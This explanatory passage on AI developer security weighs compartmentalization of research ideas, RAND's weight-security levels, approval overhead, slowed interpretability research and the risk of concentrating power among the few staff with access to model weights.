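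A developer also can't withdraw knowledge the way it withdraws a permission. An engineer who changes teams or leaves still remembers how a training method works. The developer can only control who learns the method, which Brass-Gershovich and colleagues call compartmentalization. They suggest drawing boundaries according to who needs an idea and where it exists (in code, documents or people's heads), with tighter boundaries around ideas that are easy to apply elsewhere or will stay valuable for long. Some techniques give an advantage for only a few weeks and may not be worth compartmentalizing.

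One example of the method involves a fictional researcher, Dr. Chen, who selects training data. Another team has invented a recipe for training models with much less computing power, and Chen needs to know how the recipe depends on the data.

| Level | How the company separates its research | What Chen receives |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | It protects accounts and devices, but any employee can read any team's work | The whole recipe |
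| 2 | Teams share sensitive work only with people who need it, and managers decide who does | A summary from the other team's leader |
| 3 | Each compartment has a codeword, a list of members, its own confidentiality agreement and software that enforces the list | A sanitized summary, sent through a monitored channel |
| 4 | Each compartment has its own encryption keys, and two people approve every transfer | The same kind of summary, with a hidden mark that identifies her copy |
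| 5 | Compartments have separate buildings and suppliers, and nobody belongs to two of the most sensitive ones | A summary that staff carry over by hand after a security review |

Chen can do her job at every level because she needs to know how the recipe responds to different data, not the recipe itself. From level 2 upward, someone who takes over her account gets only what her own team knows and what others have chosen to share. By level 4, even someone who controlled every server in her compartment would learn nothing stored in the other one. Her technical skill, or that of someone who hacks her account, makes little difference. But an insider on the team that invented the recipe can still memorize it.

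The burden on research rises quickly with each level. Levels 1 and 2 are close to ordinary good practice. At level 3, staff notice the restrictions, which include a ban on using personal devices for AI research and checks on information that moves between teams. Level 4 adds searches when people leave secure areas, strict rules on foreign travel, and a requirement that remote work take place only in approved locations. It also bans AI coding assistants that run on outside systems, which would hamper a company whose engineers rely on them. Level 5 prohibits all remote work on sensitive ideas and may require some staff to live on site.

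Minimizing access would also give researchers fewer chances to combine ideas, a loss that is harder to see. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues acknowledge that AI research often depends on combining findings from several areas, and they expect the conflict between security and productivity to be worse for ideas than for weights. Chen was lucky to know what to ask for, because a researcher who has never heard of another team's discovery can't request a summary of it.

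The experts at RAND's workshop mostly agreed that strong compartments offer real protection but are expensive. They disagreed about whether the protection is worth the expense for a particular company. Experts from traditional cybersecurity were more likely to doubt the value of advanced physical measures such as soundproofing and shielded rooms, while most of those from intelligence agencies considered them essential against state attackers. Each group may be generalizing from the attackers it knows best.

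### Slower research, including safety research

Restricting access to weights also slows research, and it could slow safety research more than most. Interpretability researchers try to understand what happens inside a model, so they often need to examine its weights. RAND notes that popular software for this work gives users full access to the weights and therefore fails SL3's requirements. A developer that simply enforced those requirements might stop some of the research that could reveal that a model is dangerous.

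The best way to minimize access while keeping interpretability researchers is to move their work to an isolated room or a server with limited output. They could run their tools there and take away their findings but not the weights. RAND expects such research to take place on isolated networks at SL5. The researchers would lose time adapting their tools and find it harder to work with colleagues elsewhere. Exempting safety staff from the rules would be a mistake, since a thief on the safety team could do as much damage as any other thief with the same access.

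By a rough estimate, waiting for approvals would take more time than handling them. Suppose 60 engineers each make two access requests a week, and each request takes 15 minutes of the engineer's time and 15 minutes of the approver's. That is 60 hours a week, or about one and a half full-time jobs. If each request also waits four hours for an approver, the engineers spend up to 480 hours a week waiting, although they can usually do other work in the meantime. A developer could avoid most of the waiting by always having an approver on duty, but approvers under pressure to be fast may approve requests without reading them.

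Anthropic reported that its additional code reviews did not significantly slow its engineers, partly because Claude helps review routine changes. This is encouraging, but it is the company's own assessment and covers only one of the less disruptive measures. If Claude also wrote the code, its review would be a poor substitute for a second person's. For the more disruptive measures, RAND relies on expert opinion about how much research would slow down, so a developer would benefit from trying them on one team and measuring the effect.

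### Power in fewer hands

Cutting access also gives more power to the people who keep it. If 20 people can copy a company's most capable model and only a handful can change it, that handful might secretly train a version that serves their own interests, or keep an unrestricted copy for themselves. Fewer colleagues would be able to notice. Compartments make this worse, because a potential whistleblower may know only part of what is going on.

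RAND's higher security levels limit what the few people who still have access can do. At SL5, nobody may interact with the system alone, however senior or trusted they are. SL4 requires enough guards and checks that no one person, or even two, can physically reach the weights without further approval. At SL4 the developer must also keep logs that nobody can edit, and tell staff how to go outside the company to report suspected illegitimate access, for example to the FBI if a senior official is involved. Under these rules, a developer can shrink the group without giving any member the power to act alone.

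The rules are much less effective against a chief executive who can order both approvers to agree and fire whoever refuses. The calculation about 20 and 100 people assumed that people decide independently, but two people with the same boss may not. A developer could choose approvers from different parts of the company and let an outside auditor read the logs. RAND wants the security team at SL4 to have enough authority to resist pressure from the company's leaders. That would also help, but the security team would then need oversight too.

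A developer can also keep many people informed about decisions without giving them access to the weights. It could tell a large group of staff which models it is training, who has approved each copy and what each copy is for, while only 20 people can make one. Anthropic's practice of sharing its complete risk reports with at least 200 employees is a step in this direction. Those employees can object to how the company is using the weights without being able to copy them.
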